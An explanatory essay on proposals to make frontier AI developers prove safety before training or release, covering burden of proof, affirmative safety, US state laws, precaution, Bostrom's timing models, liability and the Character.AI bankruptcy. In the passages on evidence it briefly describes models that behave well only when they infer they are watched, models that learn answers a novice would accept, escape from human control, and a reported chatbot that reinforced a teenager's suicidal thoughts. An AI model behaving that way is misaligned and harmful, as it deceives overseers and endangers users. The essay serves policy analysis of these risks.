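# The Case for Requiring AI Developers to Prove Safety Before Proceeding

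## What would it mean to make developers prove safety?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually test a new model before they release it. One common test is the dangerous capability evaluation, which checks whether the model can enable serious harm, such as by helping a novice make a biological weapon. Suppose the testers find no clear danger but know they have not tried everything a determined attacker would, so they cannot rule danger out. The developer can then either proceed or wait.

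In the United States, AI developers decide for themselves whether to train, use or release a system. Some researchers, lawyers and campaigners want the law to prohibit all three for the most capable systems until the developer has shown that the risks are acceptably low. People usually call this putting the burden of proof on the developer. The phrase covers several separate decisions, so two people can both favor it but want quite different laws.

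### Five choices behind one phrase

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two parts. The burden of production is the duty to gather and present the evidence on a question. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence leaves the question undecided. A legislature can assign them to different parties. For example, it could require developers to run the tests and hand over every result, but allow each release unless the regulator shows that the model is dangerous. The legislature also has to choose a standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden.

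Suppose testers ask a model for weapons advice in 300 different ways and it refuses every time. If the model complied with 1 in 100 such requests on average, it would refuse all 300 only about 5% of the time, so the testers can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But a model that complied with 1 in 1,000 would refuse all 300 about 74% of the time, so the testers learn very little about whether the true rate is above or below 1 in 1,000.

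If the regulator's limit is 1 in 1,000, those 300 refusals can't show whether the model is above or below it, so the release goes ahead if the regulator bears the burden of persuasion and waits if the developer does. The standard of proof matters separately. With a looser limit of 1 in 100, the 300 refusals would satisfy a regulator that wants 95% confidence, but one that wants 99% would ask for about 460. All of this assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers would do, which is a generous assumption. A strict standard also makes the burden of persuasion matter more, because more cases end undecided and whoever bears the burden loses them.

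A rule would also have to specify when developers must present their evidence. This could be before training, before the company's own staff use the model extensively, or before public release. If the rule applies only at release, a company can still build a dangerous model and run it internally, where somebody might steal it or it might escape the company's control. But if the rule applies before training, the company has to provide evidence about a model that does not exist yet.

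The last choice is whether the duty is compulsory. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises in its risk management framework that when an AI system presents unacceptable risks, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the risks can be managed. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Affirmative safety* that companies are free to ignore this advice and that NIST does not specify how much risk is too much. The advice to stop also applies only once somebody has established that an unacceptable risk exists, so even a company that followed the framework fully could continue after an inconclusive test.

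Illinois has a more recent law that sounds like a requirement to prove safety but isn't one. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Two days later, PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) said the law forces the largest AI companies "to prove their systems are safe" before the public gets them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains no such duty. It forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current "disclosure statement" on file, which could be mistaken for a licensing requirement. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, and nothing about the model. From 2028, the Act also requires a yearly audit by an outside party to check whether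 the developer has complied with the Act, including the duty to follow its own published safety framework. A developer could pass with a framework that tolerates a great deal of risk. The law is therefore compulsory and gives developers a share of the burden of production, but it doesn't shift the burden of persuasion.

Federal officials have used the same language just as loosely. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, spoke of releasing powerful models "after they've been proven safe". But the order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

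### Affirmative safety

Wasil and colleagues want a rule that does move the burden of persuasion. Under what they call affirmative safety, a developer must present positive evidence that its risks are below set limits, and a lack of evidence of danger is not enough. The rule would be binding and cover development as well as deployment, but only for highly capable systems that could cause society-wide harm.

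Regulators name the types of harm and set a risk threshold for each, which is the highest probability of that harm they will accept. Developers must then show that their risk is below each threshold. The paper's illustrative threshold is 1 in 100,000 each for biological weapons, offensive hacking, and widespread loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control and perhaps cause human extinction. The threshold is 1 in 10,000 each for mass discrimination and misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that catches society unprepared.

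The authors stress that these numbers are examples. As rules, they would need more work because they have no denominator. A limit of 1 in 100,000 could apply to each model, each developer or each year. If it applied to each model, and the industry released 50 covered models a year, each at the limit, the combined risk would be about 1 in 2,000 a year. Nuclear regulation, which the authors cite as a precedent, does specify a time period. Reactor designers must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

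The proposal also leaves the standard of proof open. A threshold sets how much risk is tolerable, but not how sure the regulator must be that a developer is below it. The regulator could combine the two by applying the limit to its overall probability of disaster, including all its doubts, but that would be extremely demanding. If there is a 1% chance that the developer's argument rests on a mistake, and a 1% chance of disaster if it does, that possibility alone adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, which is ten times the limit.

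Wasil and colleagues describe three kinds of technical evidence, which they admit overlap. Behavioral evidence comes from a model's outputs. In a sandwiching experiment, for example, a novice gives an AI system feedback while it learns a task, and an expert then checks whether it learned the task or learned to give wrong answers that a novice would accept. If it learned to give such answers, the training method has failed, and a developer has little reason to trust that method on a system whose work no human expert can check.

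Cognitive evidence comes from inside the model. In one possible test, a developer would have to tell apart two models that give identical answers on a chosen set of inputs. Training has taught one to follow instructions, and has accidentally taught the other to follow them only when it infers that someone is paying attention. Because their outputs match, the developer has to rely on interpretability tools for reading a network's internal activity. In a harder version, the testers hide an unknown number of deceptive models among 100. A developer that could reliably pick them out would have some grounds for saying that its own model behaves well for the right reasons.

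Developmental evidence comes from how the developer built the system. The example, still hypothetical, is a new, safe-by-design way of building AI that comes with mathematical guarantees about how the resulting model will behave. The authors would like it to be as cheap as current methods but expect that it may not be. If it isn't, they think governments might have to require it above some level of capability.

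Regulators would also evaluate the company. The evaluation Wasil and colleagues describe includes the company's protection against theft of the model's weights (the trained parameters, which would let a thief run the model), its safety culture, and its capacity to respond to an emergency. The developer would assemble all of this into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

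In this debate, "proof" means evidence that meets a standard, as it does in court, rather than mathematical certainty. Theorems might contribute to a safety case, mainly through developmental evidence, but setting any risk threshold above zero means accepting that some risk will remain.

Evidence that meets a set standard may still be hard to express as a number. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give only a very broad range and no clear line. Their paper, which shares an author with the 2024 proposal, recommends affirmative safety anyway. It also recommends building margins of safety into the thresholds and erring on the side of safety where data are scarce. Erring on the side of safety in effect places the burden of persuasion on the developer, who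 has to wait when the estimate is too vague to settle the matter.

### Safe until shown dangerous

The companies had meanwhile come up with a different arrangement, the responsible scaling policy, a voluntary protocol that Anthropic and the testing group ARC Evaluations put forward in 2023. Under such a policy, a company tests for dangerous capabilities as it trains larger and more capable models, and uses the results to judge what precautions it needs. Miotti (2025) argues in *Taking control* that this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because a model is presumed safe until auditors show that it is dangerous, and the company keeps training larger models in the meantime. (The paper was co-written with Akash Wasil in 2023 and addressed that year's UK AI Safety Summit.) Miotti thinks this is self-defeating when the potential harm is extinction, since the dangerous model already exists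 by the time the auditors have their evidence. The tests are also incomplete. They would need a full list of dangerous scenarios and abilities, which nobody has, and people keep discovering new abilities in models that millions already use.

This account is fair about what triggers the policies but less fair about what happens next. Miotti complains that they do not oblige a company to specify how it will respond to a bad result. Yet Anthropic's 2023 policy, as Wasil and colleagues report it, committed the company not to develop models in a higher danger class until its security was good enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the weights. At that point, the company has to show that its security is adequate before it proceeds. The two approaches differ most in the case at the start of this section, where a test finds no danger but is inconclusive. A scaling policy lets the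 company continue in that case, whereas affirmative safety requires it to stop.

Miotti would make the requirement part of a larger scheme based on computing power. Below a "danger threshold", developers would carry on as usual. Above a cap, initially set at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations of training, only a single international consortium could build models. Between the two, developers would have to provide affirmative evidence of safety. They might show that they understand how their system reaches conclusions, that it cannot deceive people autonomously, or that breaking its safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. The paper acknowledges that experts do not yet know how to show affirmative safety. This supports Miotti's view that developers are proceeding without knowing that their systems are safe, but it also means that the rule could work as a ban until the science improves.

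### The default in US law

At the end of 2026, US law on frontier models mostly requires developers to disclose and report. California acted first, in September 2025, with the statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times Miotti's cap. A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, but it chooses its own thresholds for when a capability becomes dangerous. To count as catastrophic, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but the statute sets no maximum probability for such an incident. The developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" release, so the public may not see them until the model is out.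 It must also send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York amended its own law in March 2026 to follow California's, with a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois added its audit. None of these states requires an official to approve a model on safety grounds before release, and an inconclusive test does not delay release.

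Defenders of these laws see disclosure as a sensible first step. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats California's law as a way to generate the evidence that later policy will need, and says the law should not be the last step. Politics also played a part. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while those closer to existing industry practice passed. California's governor vetoed a much stricter bill in 2024.

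### The arguments for changing it

Advocates of moving the burden to developers draw on eight main arguments:

- Some of the possible harms are irreversible, which is a reason to hold back when the evidence is unclear.
- Liability and insurance cannot do the job alone, because a catastrophe could leave a developer judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award.
- Developers can produce the safety evidence more cheaply than anyone else.
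- A regulator that must prove harm first may be unable to act until the harm has happened.
- Nobody understands how these models work well enough to presume that they are safe.
- Harm can spread too fast to correct after release, above all from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run and no one can recall.
- Companies can weaken or abandon voluntary commitments.
- Some developers themselves put the chance of catastrophe far above anything a regulator would accept.

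Even if most of these claims hold, two objections could defeat the case for the rule. It may be that no developer could meet the burden today, and the requirement may do too much harm by delaying benefits and giving the largest companies an advantage.

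## Does the threat of irreversible harm justify holding back when the evidence is unclear?

Whether to release a system after an inconclusive test depends partly on the possible gain and loss. Let B be the gain from releasing a system that turns out to be safe, and L the loss from releasing one that turns out to be dangerous, counting the effects on everybody. If the probability of danger is p, release brings an average gain of (1 − p)B and an average loss of pL, so it is worth the risk only when p is below B/(B + L).

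The limit is 50% if the loss would be as large as the gain, and about 2% if the loss would be 50 times the gain. Wasil and colleagues suggested an illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000 for loss of control, which fits a loss about 100,000 times the gain.

A developer needs better evidence to proceed when L is larger. Suppose testers can say only that p is between 0.1% and 5%. If the limit is 50%, the developer can proceed because even 5% is below it, but if the limit is 1 in 100,000, the release has to wait because even 0.1% is 100 times the limit.

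A limit of 2% leaves the case undecided, since the range includes values on both sides of it. The size of L can't decide it, because L was already used to set the limit and using it again would count it twice. So a large L justifies a strict limit, which in practice will often leave the developer waiting. Putting the burden of persuasion on the developer in undecided cases takes a further argument. One possible argument is that waiting may bring better evidence. Another is that when nobody can say how likely the worst case is, it may be reasonable to concentrate on avoiding it.

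None of this explains why a law is needed, since a developer that gave full weight to everyone's losses would apply the same limit voluntarily. The usual reason to doubt that developers would give those losses full weight is that no company could compensate people for a catastrophe.

### Waiting to learn

So far the choice has been between releasing now and never releasing. Developers can usually also wait and decide later, and an example shows when that is worth doing.

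Waiting for better evidence can be slightly better than releasing a system now, even when the risk is low enough to justify release. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it causes a loss of 1,000 if it is dangerous and earns 10 in each of two periods if it is safe. Immediate release has a positive expected value if the risk is below 20/1,020, or about 2%. At a risk of 1%, it is worth 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 9.8. If a perfect test will be ready after one period, waiting for it gives up the first period's earnings but removes all the danger, so waiting is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9.

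If the test catches only half of dangerous systems, there is a 0.5% chance that one slips through, for an average loss of 5, and waiting is worth only 4.9. In this example, waiting one period gives up 9.9 in earnings and could prevent at most 10 in expected harm, so the test has to catch more than 99% of dangerous systems to justify the delay. A test that took a tenth of a period would be worth waiting for even if it caught only 10% of them.

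If no test is coming, waiting is pointless. After one period, the system still has a 1% chance of being dangerous but only one period of earnings left, so releasing it is worth −0.1 and the best remaining choice is to do nothing.

Irreversibility matters because the harm can't be repaired afterwards. If somebody could repair it for 100, releasing the system immediately would be worth 18.8, and waiting for even a perfect test would be a mistake. So irreversibility favors waiting only when waiting brings information good enough to justify the delay.

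Quasi-option value is economists' term for the value of what one learns by delaying an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* to explain when to postpone irreversible development of the natural environment. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, lists its three ingredients as uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

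Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, show that ignoring the chance to learn always biases the decision somewhat toward going ahead at once. They also warn that the chance to learn can have a positive value and still be worth less than proceeding. With the half-reliable test above, the chance to learn is worth 4.9, but releasing now is worth twice that. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility serves to "reduce the benefits, which are then balanced against costs in the usual way", and never claimed that irreversible actions are always wrong.

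The argument is weaker if people can learn only by going ahead. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore field contains oil. Fisher and Hanemann accept that this strengthens the case for some development. They think development is less often needed to learn about environmental damage, because biologists can study a forest without anyone clearing it.

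AI falls somewhere between the two. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expects safety research to speed up sharply once developers have the actual system to study, though he assumes this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) without demonstrating it. But researchers can learn a lot from a finished model before the public gets it, so option value is a better reason for demanding evidence before release than before training. The case for an earlier deadline has to rest on the dangers of training and internal use.

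Some problems may appear only when many people use a model. Fisher and Hanemann point out that if a little development yields most of the information, an intermediate amount may be best. For an AI company, that could mean giving a few thousand customers access first, though a company that releases a model's weights openly cannot limit access this way.

A pause is unlikely to produce new information if nobody does research during it. Requiring the developer to present evidence gives it a reason to do that research, so the option-value argument also gives some support to putting the burden of production on the developer.

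### Precaution without probabilities

The example assumed that everyone knows the danger is 1%, but regulators often know much less. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2006) proposes two principles for such cases. Under the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who lack information about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should spend resources now to keep the option of preventing it later. This applies the reasoning above to regulation. Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators should take special precautions against the worst-case scenario when it is catastrophic.

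Older versions of the precautionary principle differ on who has to prove what. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, provides that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A regulator could follow that and still bear the burden of persuasion. The Wingspread statement, drawn up in 1998 by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

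Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. They argue that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate against the risk of human extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about whether that risk exists. If they are right, uncertainty does not excuse governments from acting, but requiring developers to prove safety is only one of many ways to meet the obligation.

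One way to make the idea precise is the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, but it can give silly results. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, imagines a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits and at worst would lose $10 million. Maximin favors banning it, because a ban loses nothing.

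The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to identify the situations in which maximin is sensible. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Gardiner builds on conditions that the political philosopher John Rawls had set out for a different purpose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four:

- Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees.
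- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Suppose one option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and another will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, the extra $50 isn't worth the risk of being shot.

For advanced AI, the third condition is easy to meet, since extinction is clearly unacceptable. The first is plausible too. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the probability of horrific harm from AI over the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. The second condition is the problem, because people do care about what AI might bring. Sunstein writes that eliminating its worst-case scenarios would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He makes a similar complaint about Gardiner's use of the principle for climate change,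 where cutting emissions quickly would make energy much more expensive.

Advocates of the burden can reasonably reply that a rule delaying a new model takes away only the gains from having it sooner. People can keep using the previous models until the developer shows that the new one is safe. They may lose little from a delay of a few months, compared with a catastrophe, but if the delay lasts for decades because nobody can produce the evidence, they lose a great deal and Gardiner's second condition fails.

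Economists object more generally that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein thinks this objection is mistaken because it assumes probabilities, and maximin is for cases where there aren't any. But Sunstein also thinks such cases are rare. More often, regulators can at least name a range, such as 1% to 5%, and do a break-even analysis. In the terms used here, they check whether the whole range is on one side of B/(B + L). They need something like maximin only when the range falls on both sides.

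Philosophers also disagree about the principle for other reasons. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner's claim that it captures our intuitions, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation capture them better. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for attending to the worst case. One is that when we lack precise probabilities, we should decide as if the odds are bad. The other is that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are precise. The first is a reason to wait when the estimate straddles the limit, which a large L could not provide by itself. The second would lower the limit below B/(B + L).

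Sunstein cautiously favors precaution. He says regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much they give up by avoiding it. Maximin makes most sense when the worst case is much worse and avoiding it does not require a large sacrifice. In the hardest cases, where the probability of catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, and he gives AI as an example. Waiting and learning here means letting the activity continue while studying it, which is roughly what a regulator does when it allows a release after an inconclusive test.

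### The people who die in the meantime

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging. On this view, humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether to risk surgery than like someone playing Russian roulette.

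In Bostrom's simplest model, people have on average 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old today, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. If p is the risk of extinction, launching superintelligence increases life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, so p must be below 97%. The formula B/(B + L) gives the same limit, with a gain (B) of 1,360 years and a loss (L) of 40. Even if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

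Those numbers are far from 1 in 100,000, but they come from the simple model, which compares launching now with never launching. A developer that has to prove safety can still launch later if it succeeds, so the relevant figure is the number of people who die during the delay.

About 62 million people die each year, at 170,000 a day, which is 0.8% of a world population of 8 billion. If superintelligence would have saved nearly all of them, delaying it by a year would lose as many lives on average as a 0.8% chance of extinction. If a year of safety research would halve the risk of extinction, waiting would save more lives than it loses when the current risk is above about 1.6%. So even someone who cares only about people alive today and is very optimistic about medicine should want to wait even when the risk is far below 97%.

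In Bostrom's more detailed model of the timing decision, it is usually best to launch immediately when the initial risk is low. At higher risks it is best to wait, though usually for less than ten years. Very fast or very slow safety progress favors an earlier launch, because either the risk soon becomes acceptable or waiting achieves little. The optimal delay is longer if people care less about the distant future, or if they value their 1,000th year of life less than their 50th.

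These models probably overstate the harm of a short delay. They assume a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which matches a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. The rate implied by 170,000 deaths a day is only about a third of that, because deaths are concentrated in old age. With a death rate of 2.5%, the break-even risk in the example above would be about 5% instead of 1.6%.

Bostrom prefers to develop the capability quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment. In one version, the developer runs a new safety test each time its research has cut the risk by another 20%. The tests are crude, since a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone passes nine times out of ten, but they still help. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, and Bostrom concludes that responding to evidence beats setting any fixed date. This has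 a lot in common with requiring proof of safety before release. The main disagreement is over how much risk is acceptable when the pause ends.

That depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted online for discussion opens with a warning that other important factors affect which timeline is best overall. In the comments on that post, Bostrom suggests that a focus on existing people may be one part of a more plausible view. If future people count, and humanity could last another million equally valuable years, a year's delay would lose about a millionth of that future's value. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1 in a million. Bostrom argued similarly in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of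 extinction.

Life-expectancy calculations also leave out things that many people alive today care about. They treat a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 97% of people while the rest live for 1,400 years, and few would accept the second outcome. Bostrom argues that older people should generally prefer an earlier launch, other things equal, because they have less time to wait. But Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for rushing "abhorrent" in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*, and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. People who disagree about the size of the risk will disagree about timing even if they accept all of Bostrom's ethics.

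A limit of 1 in 100,000 looks too strict if the system would end most disease and only people alive today count. Applied to 8 billion lives, it implies that the gain from proceeding is worth about 80,000 lives, which is fewer than die worldwide in half a day. But most new models won't end most disease. Waiting a few months for a model that is somewhat better than the last one at writing software could easily lead to fewer than 80,000 deaths. The objection that the limit is too strict gets stronger if every model in a long series has to wait, because the delays add up and postpone the model that transforms medicine.

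### Dangers on both sides

A regulator that has to prevent anything that might lead to disaster may have to forbid every option, including its own precautions. A pause in AI development could also go badly, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways. For example, the work could move to less careful companies or countries, or to the military. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances more suddenly when it ends. A pause meant to be short could become permanent.

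Slowing down may also leave people exposed to other dangers for longer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) examines the idea that humanity is in a "time of perils", when it has technologies that could destroy it but has not yet made itself safe from them. Getting through this period faster could be safer overall if the danger comes from spending time in it, but there is more reason to prepare if the danger comes from moving to a new technology.

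Maximin can't decide between continuing AI development and pausing it. The worst case if development continues is extinction, and the worst case if it pauses may also be extinction, from a war or pandemic that better AI would have prevented. Someone has to judge which is more likely. In a model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom summarizes, it is best to keep waiting as long as another year of safety research raises the chance of surviving the AI transition by a larger proportion than that year's other dangers lower it. By that test, a long wait with no progress is hard to justify, but a short wait is easy to justify if research is going well, since a 1% improvement would outweigh a 0.1% chance of some other catastrophe.

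Unlike a catastrophe, a delay is also something a regulator can end, by approving the model once the evidence improves. This difference is only partial, because approval can't bring back anyone who died in the meantime or undo the lead that a less careful country gained. A rule that doesn't state what evidence would be enough for approval would lose most of this advantage, because the delay might never end.

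Very large losses also pose a problem. If L includes every future generation, it may be a trillion times B, which makes the limit 1 in a trillion. No test could establish that, so the burden would amount to a permanent ban based on a danger that might be imaginary. The same reasoning could also forbid the ban, since there is surely at least a 1 in a trillion chance that banning AI leads to extinction.

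This is why Gardiner insists that threats be realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to agree on this, though they disagree about much else. A law could apply the idea by requiring the regulator to give credible grounds for concern before the developer has to answer. Limiting the rule to highly capable systems, as Wasil and colleagues do, has a similar effect. But it is hard to decide what counts as realistic. Sunstein points out that dismissing a threat as unrealistic means judging it improbable, yet the principle was supposed to be for cases where nobody can judge probabilities.

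A legislature can avoid the worst of this by choosing a fixed limit above zero. A limit of 1 in 100,000 is strict, but setting one means treating the loss as finite and accepting some risk of it. It would still be unclear how a developer could show that its risk is that low. But the worry about tiny probabilities barely applies if the risk of catastrophe is anywhere near some developers' estimates, which are not tiny.

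## Could liability and insurance do the job instead?

One alternative is to let developers proceed without proving safety and make them pay for any harm they cause. A company that expects to pay in full has a financial reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. No official has to approve models in advance, so safe ones aren't delayed.

US liability law already does part of this job. Anyone harmed by a company's failure to take reasonable care can sue it for negligence, and the company can't excuse itself by showing that its competitors are just as careless. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, give the example of a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. This was common at the time, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. They argue that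 voluntary standards such as NIST's framework can similarly carry legal force as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do.

When someone sues an AI developer for harm, the victim normally has to both produce the evidence and persuade the court, so the developer wins if the evidence is inconclusive. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it was careful, but the victim still has to show that the company's product caused the harm.

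### When liability works

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: whether private parties or officials know more about the risk, whether those who cause the harm could pay for it, whether they would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Frontier developers know far more about their models than any official does. This favors liability, because a badly informed regulator may block a safe model or insist on a useless precaution. But this knowledge advantage is smaller for catastrophes than for everyday harms. A developer can count how often its chatbot gives bad medical advice, but it has no record of catastrophes for estimating how likely the next model is to cause one.

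Liability is also cheaper to run, because courts act only after something goes wrong, while a regulator has to examine safe models as well as dangerous ones. This saving would matter a lot if the rule covered every small software company, but much less if it covers only the handful of companies building the most capable systems.

The chance that a developer will escape a lawsuit is a reason to prefer regulation to liability. If a terrorist uses an AI model to design a pathogen, investigators may never learn which model it was. If they do, the developer can argue that the terrorist is to blame. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and want a similar rule for AI. Harms such as misinformation may affect each victim too little to make suing worthwhile. After human extinction, nobody would be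 left to bring a lawsuit or hear one, so the threat of damages for extinction can't deter anybody.

Legislatures could strengthen liability by making suits easier to win, for example by presuming that the developer caused the harm unless it shows otherwise. Like a requirement to prove safety in advance, this would shift a burden of proof to developers, but only after the harm. It would do nothing about a company that can't pay the damages it owes.

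### Damages larger than the company

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes what happens when people or firms that might cause an accident have too few assets to pay for the harm. Suppose a developer has $1 trillion in assets, and its new system has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. Society's expected loss is $10 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. A $3 billion safeguard that removed the risk would leave society $7 billion better off, but the developer would be spending $3 billion to save $1 billion. It therefore declines the safeguard, even though it knows the odds and expects to lose every lawsuit.

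The same limit affects whether the developer releases the system at all. Shavell (2005) points out that people who could not pay for the harm they risk will engage in a dangerous activity too often, as well as too carelessly. Suppose a safe release would bring a gain of $100 billion, all of which goes to the developer, and a disaster would cause a $10 trillion loss. By the formula from the previous section, release is worthwhile for society only if the probability of disaster is below about 1%. But a developer that can lose only $1 trillion will find release worthwhile up to about 9%. Between those two probabilities, the developer would release the system even though society would be better off if it didn't.

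The people who run an AI company would die in an extinction along with everyone else, so they have a strong reason to avoid one even without the threat of lawsuits. But someone who stands a chance of gaining enormous wealth may accept a small risk of death, on odds that are terrible for the other 8 billion people, who get much less of the wealth.

A legislature could require developers to have enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause. In the example, a developer with $3 trillion would stand to lose just enough to make the safeguard worth buying. But this requirement would exclude a developer with $1 trillion even if its system were perfectly safe, and would reward companies for being large.

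### What happened at Character.AI

Investors valued the chatbot company Character.AI at a billion dollars in 2023. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued it over the suicide of her son Sewell Setzer III, who was 14. She accused one of its chatbots of having drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and of having reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). More lawsuits followed from other families and from state governments.

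Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The winning bid for its platform was just over $32 million, and Disney offered another $20 million to license some of its technology, as the company reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash. The court is due to consider both deals on December 7 and 8. If it approves them, they will bring in about $45 million in cash, which is less than the company owes and less than 5% of what investors thought it was worth three years earlier.

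People with claims against Character.AI probably can't pursue the buyer for whatever the company leaves unpaid. The company is asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Claimants would then have to seek payment from the sale proceeds. In US bankruptcies, secured lenders and the costs of the case are generally paid first, and people seeking damages usually share whatever remains with the other unsecured creditors. It is still unclear how much that will be. The early filings reviewed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) do not address how the court will treat the lawsuits.

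Some claimants have other ways to get paid. Levine (2026), in *Character.AI & Google Move to Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*, reports that a first group of cases settled in January 2026 on confidential terms. Garcia's case also ended in a settlement. Several families sued Google as well, which could easily pay damages that Character.AI could not. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names Character.AI's two founders as defendants.

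Character.ai's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The operational problems were severe. Bot Mutiny, relying on 404 Media's reading of the court papers, puts the company's losses at $8–9 million a month as of August, mostly from the computing power needed to run its chatbots. It would be wrong to conclude that lawsuits destroyed the company, or that it was reckless because it knew it couldn't pay.

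But the case illustrates a problem that the $1 trillion example leaves out. Victims can collect only what a company has when they win, which may be years after it released the product, and by then the company may have spent the money. A high valuation also mostly reflects the profits investors expect in the future, and they would presumably stop expecting those profits from a developer whose system had just caused a catastrophe. So a developer worth $1 trillion on the day of release might have much less than that to lose in court.

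### Why insurers avoid some risks

Insurance could pay for harm that exceeds a developer's assets. It could also make developers safer, since an insurer that stands to lose money has a reason to inspect its customers and charge the careless ones more. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, urges insurers to promote good practice in this way instead of refusing to cover AI.

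Insurers can do this only for risks they can pool. If an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1% chance a year of a fire that costs $300,000, it should expect about 100 fires and $30 million in claims a year. If the fires are independent, it will rarely see more than 130, so it can charge each owner a little over $300 a year and be confident of paying every claim.

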